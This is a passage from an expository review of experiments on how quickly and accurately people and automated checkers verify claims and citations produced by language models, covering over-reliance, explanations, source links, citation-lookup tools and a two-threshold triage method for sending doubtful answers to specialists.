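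In the first round with software, the students' improvement came from claims on which the software was right. They had started with 56 wrong verdicts. They corrected 32 after the software gave the right verdict, and kept eight despite it. The software was also wrong on the remaining 16, and they corrected none of these, probably because its verdict often matched theirs and gave them no reason to look again. The software was wrong on another 23 claims that the students had originally judged correctly. They switched to the wrong verdict on four of these and kept their own on 19.

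No group rechecked the claims without software, so some of the gain may have come from looking at the same claims several times.

Someone who called every test claim unsupported would have scored 84%, far more than the 60.8% the students scored alone. But the students had no reason to expect so many errors, since only 27% of the other claims in the sample were unsupported. Their score therefore mostly measures how often specialists catch subtle planted errors, and their accuracy on an ordinary report could be higher.

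Huang and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for altered and supported claims, but their totals imply that the students missed between 33 and 56 of the 120 planted errors. The students caught 64 errors if they judged all 23 supported claims correctly, and 87 if they judged all of those claims incorrectly. Even separate figures would not allow a fair comparison of right and wrong claims, because the researchers chose supported claims that were easy to confirm. There were also few students, about five if each had three of the 15 reports.

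The work took more than 400 hours, including the time the researchers' own team spent checking another 323 claims about computer science. The average over all rounds was about 25 minutes per claim. A difficult claim could take hours, especially if it was slightly outside the checker's specialty. In a pilot study, people who worked on training language models were slower and made more mistakes when they checked a report on how such models retrieve documents.

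Judging a disagreement took less time than checking a claim from the beginning. The first round, in which the students worked alone, took 65.5% of the time for 621 claims, and the next took 21.1% for 361. The second round therefore took a little over half as long per claim, although the students had already read the reports by then. These times combine right and wrong claims.

Huang and colleagues also report that people in the pilot study concentrated well on the first several claims and then became less accurate, but give no figures. If so, a checker who works from beginning to end may be more likely to miss an error in the last paragraph than one in the first, which the example with 20 claims doesn't account for.

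### Do a model's explanations make errors easier to find?

The reasons a model gives for its answer may expose the faulty step, but they may also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "error verifiability" for how well these reasons help a reader tell whether the answer is right.

Their measure compares a judgement made from the answer alone with one made after reading the explanation. This gives four cells.

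| The answer is | Judgement without the explanation | What a good explanation should do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted | Reveal the error |
| Wrong | Rejected | Leave the verdict unchanged |
| Right | Rejected | Show that the answer is right |
| Right | Accepted | Leave the verdict unchanged |

For each cell, Zhu and colleagues calculate the share of correct judgements once the explanation is visible. The score is the average of the four shares:

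$$v_{\text{bal}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\,(v_1 + v_2 + v_3 + v_4).$$

Averaging the shares prevents a reader who accepts every answer from getting a high score. If a model is right 90% of the time, that reader is also right 90% of the time. But their shares are 1 in both cells for right answers and 0 in both cells for wrong ones, so they score only 0.5.

In one study, 19 undergraduates judged answers to 40 competition-level mathematics problems, ten from each cell. Each student saw eight answers with an explanation and eight without, and had up to four minutes for each. They were right 83.6% of the time without an explanation and 80.9% with one. The difference is about four judgements out of roughly 150 of each kind, too small to show that explanations do harm, but the result suggests that they add little for people who can solve the problems themselves.

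The larger experiments used language models as raters. They included models at several stages of training, including preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. Before preference training, explanations from the model Tulu3.1-8B helped raters catch 71.7% of the wrong answers to school mathematics problems that they had accepted without an explanation. After preference training, this fell to 60.2%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes all explanations more fluent, which removes signs that would reveal an error.

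That is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. The same measure fell for a second model on the same problems, from 61.2% to 57.4%, but on the general-knowledge test MMLU it rose slightly for Tulu, from 28.6% to 29.9%. The fall may also have another explanation. Tulu's accuracy on the school problems rose from 66% to 82% during preference training, so the problems it still got wrong may have been harder ones, where errors are difficult to spot however the model writes.

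Zhu and colleagues also found that more accurate models tended to have lower scores, mainly because the raters accepted more of their wrong answers. On the mathematics tests, the strongest models made only a few errors in 200 questions, so their scores are imprecise. The MMLU result is based on more errors, since DeepSeek-V3 got about a sixth of the questions wrong. Its explanations led raters to reject only 5% of the wrong answers they had accepted without an explanation, compared with 48% for the weaker OLMo2-7B.

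Changing the format of an explanation may help people find the faulty step. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), participants identified the exact step that contained the error 66.1% of the time when they read the model's reasoning as plain text, and 85.2% of the time when they used an interactive graph of the same kind of reasoning. When Zhu and colleagues rewrote explanations as numbered steps, all three language models they tested scored lower on school mathematics. But they tested static text on language models, not an interactive display on people.

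For general-knowledge questions, adding information worked better than rewriting. Zhu and colleagues had a stronger model check each claim in an explanation, then inserted a note after any claim that was false or that the model couldn't verify. The score rose by 0.03 to 0.09 for all three models on both tests.

None of these experiments used questions about the research literature. A mathematical explanation contains the steps a reader needs to check, so a careful reader can find the error without looking anything up. An explanation of what bees can learn consists of further claims about studies, and each needs a source. The biologist would therefore probably gain more from a reference to the passage supporting each of the 20 claims than from a longer explanation of why they are true.

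## Do people spend longer on wrong answers when they are timed?

People in experiments tend to stop checking much sooner than the biologist with 20 claims did. When timed, they spend slightly longer on wrong answers in some conditions but not in others, and none of the differences is close to the tenfold gap in the earlier examples.

Few experiments allow a comparison of the time people spend on right and wrong answers. Researchers often record how long people take over each answer but average the times for right and wrong answers together, as Huang and colleagues did with their 400 expert-hours. Of the experiments below, only one reports separate average times for right and wrong answers to the same questions, and two others compare the times less directly.

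### Time spent and time required

A biologist might find the multiplication claim plausible and move on after ten seconds, but a proper check would still take as long as before. Accepting a model's wrong answer is called over-reliance.

Over-reliance makes the difference between right and wrong answers look smaller than it is. Someone who hasn't noticed an error has no reason to treat the answer differently from a right one. Let $q$ be the share of wrong answers that people catch, $T_c$ the average time they take when they catch one, and $T_m$ the average time when they miss one. The average time they spend on wrong answers is then

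$$qT_c + (1-q)T_m.$$

If people take one minute to accept any answer and five minutes to catch a wrong one, but catch only a quarter of the wrong answers, they spend an average of two minutes on each wrong answer. The average recorded time for wrong answers is then only twice that for right ones, even though catching an error takes five times as long as accepting an answer.

People can also search for a long time and still reach the wrong verdict. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people difficult medical questions with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. One participant reported checking carefully through web searches and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right. Recorded time therefore doesn't by itself show whether the check was sound or the answer was easy to check.

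### Wrong answers with sources took slightly longer

The most direct comparison comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), in which Kim and colleagues asked 308 people eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI assistant answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither. Each question had a right and a wrong version of the answer, so any difference in time between right and wrong answers isn't just due to some questions being harder.

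| What came with the answer | Average time, right answers | Average time, wrong answers | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63 seconds | 53 seconds | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 65 seconds | 63 seconds | 82.8% |
| Sources | 74 seconds | 83 seconds | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 78 seconds | 86 seconds | 76.9% |

People spent 12% longer on wrong answers than on right ones when the answers came with sources but no explanation. When the answers had neither, people spent 15% less time on the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study could answer, so the wrong answers probably seemed more plausible than the right ones. They think this reversal comes from their questions and wouldn't hold in general.

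If so, the time the sources added is a better measure. They increased the time people spent by 11 seconds on right answers and 30 seconds on wrong ones. The increase was probably larger for wrong answers because some people found a conflict between the answer and a source and took time to resolve it. In written comments, 45 participants said they went against the assistant's answer when its sources contradicted it.

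The difference might have been larger if more people had looked at the sources. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one. When there was no explanation, people opened a source for about 28% of both right and wrong answers, so the extra time on wrong answers probably came from what they read after opening it. When people opened a source, they took 2.11 minutes on average instead of 1.08, and they rejected 37% of wrong answers instead of 24%.

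The formula above gives a rough idea of how much extra checking time over-reliance hides. Suppose that people who accepted a wrong answer with sources took 74 seconds, the average for a right one. The people who rejected it must then have taken about 103 seconds on average, 38% longer than for a right answer. This is only a guess, because some people will have rejected the answer on a hunch without checking.

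The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so a participant who opened one could often find a fact that contradicted the wrong answer. Anyone who sees that Brazil has about 213 million of South America's 440 million people can immediately reject "more than two thirds". The biologist checking the multiplication claim has no such source. The experiment therefore measured how long people spend on wrong answers when a link leads to evidence against them. In that case, even a careful checker should need only slightly more time for a wrong answer than for a right one.

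*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) found something similar when people answered questions about videos, some of them with an AI assistant that was either helpful or deceptive. With long videos, people who had the deceptive assistant finished 24.1% faster than people who had only the video, though the helpful assistant sped people up more. With short videos, people who had the deceptive assistant were 1.5% slower than people without AI. The paper suggests that some participants became suspicious and spent time verifying the answers. However, a short video is quick to rewatch and contains everything needed to check an answer.

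### Answers that broke an instruction took no longer

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested for a difference in time and found none. They gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that had to be installed within a week. Each person read three plans from an AI assistant, two of which broke a stated requirement, for example by recommending a lock that would take two weeks to install. Half the participants first answered two questions from the assistant about their preferences.

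Among participants who had answered questions, review time didn't differ detectably between plans that met all the requirements and plans that broke one ($p = 0.94$). They averaged 53.3 seconds on plans without a violation, and the overall average of 55.0 seconds implies about 56 seconds on plans with one. For participants who hadn't answered questions, the averages imply about 83 seconds with a violation and 75.5 without. Zheng and colleagues don't report a test of the second difference, and times varied so much between people that it could easily be due to chance.

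Many people hadn't noticed the violations, which helps explain why they didn't slow down. Participants could ask for changes to any paragraph of a plan, but left 57% of the faulty paragraphs unchanged when the assistant hadn't asked them questions, and 66% when it had. At the end, the researchers pointed out each violation and asked whether the participant had noticed it. People who reported noticing it had left the faulty paragraph unchanged 24% of the time, compared with 92% for those who had noticed no problem.

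The result applies only partly to factual errors, because the facts in the faulty paragraphs were accurate. The requirements also stayed on the screen beside the plan, so participants could check it by comparing three requirements with about 200 words, which takes roughly as long whether the plan passes or fails. Checking a claim about research, however, can mean opening papers and searching for others, which should account for most of the extra time a wrong answer takes.

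In a pilot study, the researchers had also tried answers that contradicted their own sources. Six of the 21 participants identified the broken requirement in the plans they saw, but only one identified the factual error, so the researchers dropped factual errors from the main study. If people typically miss such errors, an experiment with them could easily find no difference in average time either, because most participants would never start looking for one.

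### Faster checking with passages, explanations and highlights

Other experiments compare ways of helping people check answers. They report only total times for right and wrong answers combined, so they can't show which takes longer to check, but they do report how many errors people missed.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check answers that a model had supposedly extracted from three news articles about endangered animals. Each person judged 15 answers, of which 30% on average were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and a third group had a model's explanation of why the answer was correct or not.

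| Help for the checker | Average time per accurate judgement | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | 19% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | 60% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. If 30% of answers are wrong, a group with acceptance rate $A$ and accuracy $P$ must have accepted a share $(A - P + 0.3)/0.6$ of the wrong ones. These shares are approximate, but they agree with the researchers' finding that people given the explanations were significantly worse at detecting errors.

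People judged each answer about 20 seconds faster with the explanations than with the full article, but they accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Overall accuracy hardly fell, because they also accepted almost all of the right ones. The researchers had asked the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. For some wrong answers, it explained why they were incorrect instead, but it presumably argued convincingly for others. With a more neutral instruction, people might have missed fewer errors.

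People with the three paragraphs caught the most errors, but by the same calculation, they accepted only about 84% of the right answers, compared with 91% for people with the full article. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have preferred to reject an answer when the paragraphs weren't enough to show whether it was right. A strict time limit can also lead people to reject right answers.

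The times are also hard to interpret because they include only accurate judgements. A participant who accepted every answer in five seconds without checking would affect the average only through the right answers. Only about 15% of the accurate judgements in the explanation group were of wrong answers, compared with 29% in the group with three paragraphs. If rejecting a wrong answer took 20 seconds longer than accepting a right one, this difference alone would make the explanation group's average about 3 seconds shorter. That is less than half of the actual 7.6-second difference, so the explanations probably did speed people up.

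Many of the planted errors plainly contradicted the article. One article was about capercaillie, a large grouse, in Scotland, and the wrong answer placed the study in Alberta, Canada. Another wrong answer replaced motion-activated cameras with drones. A reader can confirm the right answer or reject the wrong one from the same sentence in the article, so there is little reason to expect one to take longer than the other. A third wrong answer listed the threats to the bird as logging, road traffic and feral pigs, when the correct answer named predators and changes in spring weather. Rejecting it could take longer, because the reader has to check that the article doesn't mention those threats anywhere.

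The researchers compared simple answers, such as the location, with lists and summaries. Accuracy was lower for lists and summaries, and the explanations did most of their harm there. The researchers didn't report times for the two kinds of answer. Comparing the times for right and wrong answers of each kind would help test whether errors take longer to refute when a reader can't reject them from a single sentence.

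Coloured highlights can have a similar effect to explanations. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had a model mark the facts in a question and show where its answer used them. They then asked 63 students to judge answers to arithmetic and reading problems, half of which were wrong, with at most two minutes for each. Students who saw highlights took 47.26 seconds on average, and those who didn't took 62.38.

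The highlights raised students' accuracy on right answers from 78.8% to 84.5% but lowered it on wrong answers from 72.2% to 54.8%. Students with highlights accepted 45% of the wrong answers, while students without them accepted 28%. Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are usually right more than half the time, which favours the highlights. From their figures, highlights would raise overall accuracy if the model were right more than about 75% of the time, but students would still accept a larger share of its errors.

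Because the times combine right and wrong answers, the students may have saved time by finding the relevant facts faster, by accepting more answers without a full check, or both.

Researchers saw this trade-off with earlier models too. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si and colleagues found that people took 2.5 minutes per claim with retrieved text and 1.0 minute with a model's explanation. They were also more likely to accept a false claim if the explanation supported it. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations again made people rely on an AI's predictions more often, and much of the increase was in reliance on wrong predictions.

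### What makes people look again?

A wrong answer can only take longer to check if something leads the reader to doubt it. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) studied what people do when nothing leads them to doubt an answer. In spring 2023, they asked 90 people to choose between pairs of cars by comparing the ratio of cargo space to length. Some used an ordinary search engine, and others used a tool based on GPT-3.5 that answered questions directly but gave no sources.

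People with the language model took 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 minutes for those with the search engine. On the first four choices, both groups were right more than 90% of the time. The fifth involved the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The model tended to give the real figure for its cargo space with the seats up, but people needed the figure with the seats down. On that choice, 47% of people with the language model were right, compared with 93% of those with the search engine.

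Of the 51 people who used the model, 27 received a wrong answer, and all 27 chose the wrong car. None of them rephrased the question or looked up a measurement separately. They spent no extra time refuting the answer, although the search engine group's results suggest a few minutes would have been enough. Their ratings suggest they didn't notice anything was wrong, since they considered the tool about as reliable as the other group considered the search engine.

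In a second experiment with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues coloured a measurement red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. Accuracy on the difficult choice was 26% without colours, 53% with red alone, and 58% when green marked the other measurements. Among people who began by asking for the full comparison, 2 out of 19 asked a meaningful follow-up question without colours. With colours, 5 out of 24 did so when the first answer was right, and 15 out of 31 when it was wrong.

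This is some of the best evidence that people can direct their effort towards wrong answers, although the measure is the number of questions, not the time spent. However, the researchers made the model wrong and uncertain at the same time, by giving it the correct measurements for everything except the first question of the difficult task. If a model were confident about a false claim, nothing would appear in red, and the reader might take this as a reason not to check.

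Showing people search results also helps them doubt wrong answers. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 560 people to rate the accuracy of a model's answers from 1 to 5. Some answers were genuine, some contained a minor invention and some contained a major one. One group saw only the answers, another saw three search results with each answer, and a third ran its own searches.

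| | Genuine answers | Minor inventions | Major inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Three results provided | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

About nine in ten of the search results contained a correct answer, yet people still rated the minor inventions above the middle of the scale. Those who searched for themselves were also less confident in their ratings of minor inventions (3.73 out of 5) than of genuine answers (4.32). We would expect this if a search can confirm a right answer but often leaves some doubt about a wrong one. However, these ratings don't measure time, and Nahar and colleagues don't report how long people took over each kind of answer. They also excluded 25 submissions with unusually short or long completion times, which is a common way to remove careless participants but could also remove someone who kept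 searching for evidence that didn't exist.

The medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues recorded how often people searched. Participants saw the model's uncertainty as a single score, as colours on individual words, as a diagram with a score for each argument, or not at all. With the diagram, they ran a web search for about 16% of right answers and 34% of wrong ones. With coloured words or no uncertainty display, search rates didn't differ significantly between right and wrong answers. The diagram also reduced the total number of searches, perhaps because people felt that the answers had already been checked. The researchers timed every question but report only that the time didn't differ significantly between the displays.

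In their comments, some participants said they checked answers because chatbots had given them wrong ones before, and others because a link was broken or the model's uncertainty was high. One person wrote that at around 50% "I had to really dig". Of those who saw an uncertainty display, 21 never verified an answer. They mostly said that they trusted the AI or thought its summary already covered everything important.

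In all four groups, people accepted around half of the wrong answers, even though many had searched or opened links. Villavicencio and colleagues attribute this partly to the questions being difficult for participants, none of whom worked in medicine. A specialist would understand the sources better but could still skip a check. Most of the scientists in Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study didn't check the citations at first.

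### Would the same be true of a check that takes an hour?

Most of the judgements in these experiments took between half a minute and four minutes, whereas Huang and colleagues' specialists averaged about 25 minutes per claim. So we cannot conclude from the 12% difference with sources that a literature researcher needs only 12% longer to refute a wrong answer than to confirm a right one.

The main reason is that the short experiments mostly either used closed collections, such as a single article, a video or a list of requirements, or gave people links to pages with the right answer. Checking an unsupported claim takes a long search when people have neither. None of these experiments included a claim that the checker could refute only by searching widely and finding nothing.

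Time limits and flat payment also discourage long searches. The students in the highlighting study had to decide within two minutes. A limit like this cuts off the longest checks, so if wrong answers take longer, it reduces their average checking time the most. The participants who answered Kim and colleagues' eight questions had no such limit, but they received \$3.75 however long they took.

A researcher who is about to base a year of work on a claim has much more reason to keep checking it than a participant in an experiment. But researchers also face deadlines, and may trust a model that has been right many times before. In most of these experiments, at least half of the answers were wrong, and participants who noticed this may have become more suspicious than they would be with a good model. The difference in time spent on right and wrong answers may therefore be larger or smaller in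 researchers' own work than in the experiments.

An experiment could measure this directly by timing specialists as they check answers to questions in their own field. Each question would have a right and a wrong answer of similar length and style, and each specialist would see only one of them, chosen at random. The wrong answers should include claims that a source contradicts, claims that no source supports or contradicts, fabricated references and generalisations from a single small study. Grouping these together would hide the most important differences, since a contradicted claim may take no longer to check than a right one.

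It is difficult to be sure that a claim has no support anywhere. The organisers could solve this by using a closed collection for part of the experiment, such as 2,000 papers they had already searched thoroughly. They could then repeat it with the open literature, where the checking would be more realistic but they would be less certain of the right verdicts.

To separate time spent from time required, the organisers could tell half the specialists to stop checking when they normally would, and the other half to continue until they could hand in either a supporting passage or a record of searches that met an agreed standard. The first group would show how long specialists spend checking and how often they rely on a wrong answer. The second would show how long a sound check takes by that standard. The choice of standard would affect the result, so it would be worth trying a strict one and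 a looser one.

The specialists should receive an hourly wage and a bonus for correct verdicts, so that they don't lose money by checking carefully. If a specialist hasn't finished after, say, three hours, the organisers should record that the check took at least that long. Recording exactly three hours would underestimate the average, and leaving the check out would be worse. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends before every patient has recovered, and their statistical methods would work here too.

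The organisers should report times for accurate and inaccurate verdicts separately. Otherwise, the short times of specialists who accepted wrong answers would again hide how long others took to refute them. The organisers could also vary the share of wrong answers, perhaps between 10% and 50%, to see whether people check less carefully when a model is usually right.

Such an experiment might not need to be very large. Suppose checking times varied as much, relative to their average, as they did for wrong answers with sources in Kim and colleagues' study. Then about 17 checks of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting a twofold difference, and about 650 of each would give the same chance of detecting a 12% difference. Specialists' times probably vary more, since some checks take minutes and others take hours, and several checks by one person provide less information than the same number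 by different people. But at 25 minutes each, 34 checks would take only about 14 hours. Ten times as many would take about 140 hours, roughly a third of the time Huang and colleagues' checkers spent.

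## Can software take over the checking?

A program can run in seconds the searches that would take a biologist an afternoon. But if it finds no study in which bees learn to multiply, its result is as ambiguous as the biologist's would be, because either there is no such study or the program missed it. How much work the program saves depends largely on whether it can distinguish these two cases.

Checking programs differ in how much they read. Some only look up references in databases. Others compare a claim with the short extracts in search results, and the most thorough open whole papers.

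### Looking up references

The simplest checker looks up a reference's DOI at doi.org and flags the reference if the DOI doesn't exist. If the connection fails, a well-designed program neither flags nor clears the reference.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) compared this method with others on 1,119 references, mostly to machine-learning papers. Of these, 606 were faulty. The researchers made most of the faulty ones by altering real references, for example by swapping in another paper's authors. Others were to works that don't exist.

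| Checker | Faulty references caught | Correct references flagged | Estimated cost per 1,000 references |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup | 21.8% | 4.3% | $0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | at least $3.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | $5.00 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | $1.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | $0.25 |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | $5.61 |
| bibtex-updater | 82.0% | 5.1% | $0 |

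The researchers tested the language models in May 2026, except for Claude Opus 4.7, which they tested in September. Their own program, bibtex-updater, compares a reference's details with several databases. They developed it alongside the test, so it would probably do worse on other references.

Kim and colleagues also grouped the errors by how much work a person would need to find them. GPT-5.1 caught all of the easiest errors (those that take at most one lookup), 75% of those that require comparing several details, and 83% of the hardest. The last figure is higher than the second because the hardest group includes many wholly invented papers, which models tend to flag as unfamiliar. GPT-5.1 did worse on small changes to real references, catching only 45% of swapped author lists and 58% of titles that differed from the real one by a word or two.

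A model without search tools can't look up a paper, so it may mistake a real paper that is missing from its training text for an invented one. On papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1's rate of false alarms rose from 41.1% to 75.9%.

A person has to investigate each false alarm. If 2% of references are faulty, a set of 1,000 contains 20. Claude Opus 4.7 would catch 18 of them but also flag about 150 correct references. The software would cost $5, and clearing the false alarms at 3 minutes each would take more than seven hours. Confirming all 980 correct references by hand would take 49 hours.

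Giving GPT-5.1 access to databases didn't reduce its false alarms, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match. To isolate the effect of this rule, Kim and colleagues looked up every title in Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv. When they flagged a reference if any of the three had no match, they wrongly flagged 72.9% of the correct references. When they flagged it only if all three had no match, this fell to 4.9%, because a real paper is often missing from one database but much less often from all three.

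The stricter rule caught only 25.1% of the faulty references, compared with 83.5% for the looser one, because an altered reference to a real paper usually still matches by title. To catch these, a program has to compare the other details too, as bibtex-updater does. It also labels references it can't settle as unsettled, and 14% of references received that label. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used search tools to check 237 unsettled references, and any that remained unsettled were flagged. The combination caught 99.0% of the faulty references and flagged 3.7% of the correct ones.

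A separate set of 341 references that ChatGPT wrote for literature reviews is closer to what a researcher would have to check. Bibtex-updater flagged all 139 invented articles, but it also wrongly flagged 7.6% of the correct references. It caught only three of the 12 references that named the wrong authors for a real article. The set contains only journal articles, because the databases don't reliably cover books, chapters and websites. A checker's failure to find a book is therefore hardly evidence that the book doesn't exist.

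### From search extracts to whole papers

A program can't tell from a catalogue alone whether a source supports a claim. VERISCORE compares each claim with extracts from up to ten Google results. Huang and colleagues ran it and three similar programs with GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, on the 621 claims their PhD students had checked. The programs had to label each claim supported or unsupported, and were right 52.5% to 58.5% of the time. Based on the published figures, about 60% of the claims were supported, so labelling every claim supported would have been right slightly more often.

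The programs made most of their mistakes on supported claims. VERISCORE recognised only 37% of these and, by calculation, more than half of the claims it called unsupported were supported. Huang and colleagues explain that such programs often label a claim "unsupported" when their search fails, and that the evidence for a research claim rarely fits in one extract.

DeepFact-Eval, Huang and colleagues' own checker, reads much more. It reads the whole report that contains the claim to establish what the claim means. It then writes several search queries, summarises the documents it finds, and uses follow-up questions to look for details that the summaries left out. If the evidence is still insufficient, it searches again, up to a limit. It was right 83.4% of the time with GPT-4.1, at $1.16 a claim, and 87.2% with GPT-5.

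DeepFact-Eval recognised 88% of the supported claims, and by the same calculation, only about a fifth of its "unsupported" verdicts were wrong. DeepFact-Eval and VERISCORE each identified roughly three quarters of the unsupported claims, so almost all of DeepFact-Eval's improvement came from recognising more of the supported ones.

Reading more doesn't guarantee this result. GPT-Researcher, a general research program that Huang and colleagues adapted for the test, recognised 99% of the supported claims but also accepted nearly four fifths of the unsupported ones. Its overall accuracy was 69.1%. Huang and colleagues say that programs like this accept a source as support if it covers a similar topic.

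The comparison may favour DeepFact-Eval, because the students had revised some of their verdicts after reading its reasons. The scores also don't separate contradicted claims from inconclusive ones.

Checking a report with 300 claims using DeepFact-Eval would cost about $350. Checking ten related claims together reduces the cost to $0.21 a claim but lowers accuracy to 76.3%.

RefVerifier has an easier task, because it searches only the works that a manuscript cites. *Ref Verifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) reports a median time of 634 seconds per manuscript. The median manuscript had 39 references and about 60 claims, which works out to roughly ten seconds per claim. In a test on eight manuscripts with the 2026 model GPT-5.6 Terra, the program's verdicts matched a human annotator's 71% of the time. In many of the disagreements, the annotator judged a claim supported and the program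 judged it only partially supported. Few of the claims were unsupported, so the test shows little about how well the program refutes such claims.

RefVerifier's main obstacle is access to the full text of papers. In a separate test, it found the full text of 57.6% of 992 references. The rate was 86% in computer science but only 35% in biomedicine. Of the 421 references it couldn't get, 113 had a free copy.

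RefVerifier returns "not enough information" when it can't decide, and reserves "not supported" for claims that the source contradicts. But reviewers who tried it noticed that it returned "not supported" for some paywalled papers after reading only the freely visible first pages. It can also miss the evidence in a complete paper. The three passages it selected included the right one for 68% of citations to full papers, compared with 98% when it searched only abstracts.

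RefVerifier links each verdict to the passage it is based on, so a reviewer can read that passage in the paper. Most of the 11 reviewers who tried the program strongly agreed that they would check a "not supported" verdict themselves.

### When a checker relies on an incomplete record

A missing record can mislead a language model even when it has better evidence. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested this with internet technical standards, which newer documents sometimes replace. They wrote 48 answers that each cited a replaced standard, and asked four models to check them. The models saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both the old and new documents, but no sentence saying that one had replaced the other.

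In some conditions, Shah and colleagues also gave the models an entry from a record of replacements. They had deleted half of the replacements from this record, so it listed 24 outdated standards as still in force. The table shows how many of these 24 errors each model detected.

| Model | Documents only | Record with "in force" | Record with "no replacement recorded" | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
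|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Unlike "in force", the entry "no replacement recorded" is true for these standards, because it means only that the record contains no replacement. Even with that entry, all four models caught far fewer errors than they did from the documents alone.

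The warning restored most of the catches for three models, but it also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced, compared with none when it had the same record without the warning. The record was correct about all of these, so the warning may have led the model to disregard the record rather than weigh it better against the documents.

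The models also had no way to report that the record and the documents disagreed. When Shah and colleagues added this option, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 errors, while the other models rarely or never did.

The comparison between models is uncertain because it used only 24 errors, but all four also caught fewer errors in a second test with different entries missing. By the end of 2026, the Gemini, GPT and Claude models all had newer versions. The study doesn't involve research findings, but a literature database with gaps could mislead a checker in the same way.

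### Checking many papers at once

Researchers may also ask an ordinary chatbot to do the checking. *PaperAsk* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash through their usual web interfaces, giving them links to papers and asking whether each paper supported a claim. With three papers in a request, 12% to 18% of responses contained a mistake or a missing verdict, and with ten papers, 54% to 72% did.

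Part of this increase comes from having more papers per response, because a single wrong verdict made the whole response fail. If the models had been as accurate per paper with ten papers as with three, 35% to 48% of the longer responses would have failed. The actual rates were higher, so accuracy per paper also fell. For GPT-5, the implied error rate per paper rose from about 4% to 12%.

The models did much better when the researchers supplied the full text directly. When they received three papers this way, only 1% to 3% of their responses failed. Through the web interface, the models often read the abstract first and stopped if it seemed sufficient, so they could miss evidence later in the paper. They also retrieved pages that nobody had asked for, and these pages sometimes conflicted with the papers.

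Wu and colleagues also asked the models to find papers on a topic. The models found between 33% and 38% of the relevant ones. In one case, GPT-5 reported finding no papers from August 2023 on a method for watermarking text. When the researchers named one and asked whether it fitted the request, GPT-5 answered that it did.

A failed search by such a system is therefore weak evidence that a claim has no support. Suppose a claim has an 80% chance of having support and, when support exists, a search finds it 35% of the time. After a failed search, the chance that support exists is still 72%.

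### Which answers should a person check?

An imperfect checker can still save time if people examine only the doubtful cases. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) propose a method with two thresholds. A simple automatic check scores each answer. The system accepts answers above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest for a more demanding check, such as a specialist's judgement.

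To see where the thresholds come from, suppose that the score $w$ is an accurate probability that the answer is right. Let one expensive check cost 1, accepting a wrong answer cost $a$, and rejecting a right answer cost $b$. The average cost is then $a(1-w)$ for accepting the answer and $bw$ for rejecting it, so the lowest average cost is

$$\min\{1,\; a(1-w),\; bw\}.$$

If $a = 20$ and $b = 5$, the system should accept answers that score above 95%, reject those below 20%, and send the others to the specialist.

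The method saves little unless many scores are close to 0% or 100%. If 90% of answers are right, a score of 90% for every answer is accurate on average, but the specialist then has to check every answer. Some scores are even less useful. When Kim and colleagues tested citation checkers, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 each had a median confidence of 95% whether they were right or wrong.

The accuracy of the scores is usually unknown in advance, so Kiyani and colleagues' method adjusts the thresholds as results come back from the slow check. It also sends that check a small random sample of the answers it would otherwise have accepted or rejected, because without this sample it would have no data on the wrong answers it accepts or the right answers it rejects.

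The user sets one limit on the share of wrong answers that the system accepts unchecked, and another on the share of right answers that it rejects unchecked. The method guarantees, with a probability such as 95%, that neither share exceeds its limit by more than a certain margin. This guarantee holds for any questions and any model, however good or bad the quick check is.

The margin shrinks as the number of answers grows, but it can be large. With 1,000 wrong answers and spot checks on 10% of answers, its largest term at 95% probability is

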